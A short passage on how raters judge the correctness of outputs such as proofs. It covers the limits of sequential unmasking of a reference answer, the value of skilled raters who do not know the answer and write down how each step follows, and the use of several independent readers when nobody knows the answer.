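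Sequential unmasking still partly works, because the rater eventually receives the reference answer. But a rater who still cannot follow the reasoning can only compare it superficially with the reference. That may be enough to check a number or a name, but not to judge a proof that takes a different approach or one that copies the reference except for a crucial error.

A better rater for such tasks has the relevant skill but doesn't know the answer, such as a mathematician who has never seen the problem. The mathematician can judge whether each step follows, and has no reference solution to fill in missing steps from. A skilled rater may still silently repair gaps, but any additions are easier to see if the mathematician is asked to write down how each step follows from the one before, using only what is on the page.

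When nobody knows the answer, there is nothing to reveal at the second stage or to score comprehension against. Several skilled readers can still independently write down what they think the output claims. If their interpretations differ, the output is probably ambiguous. Even if they agree, the claim may still be false.
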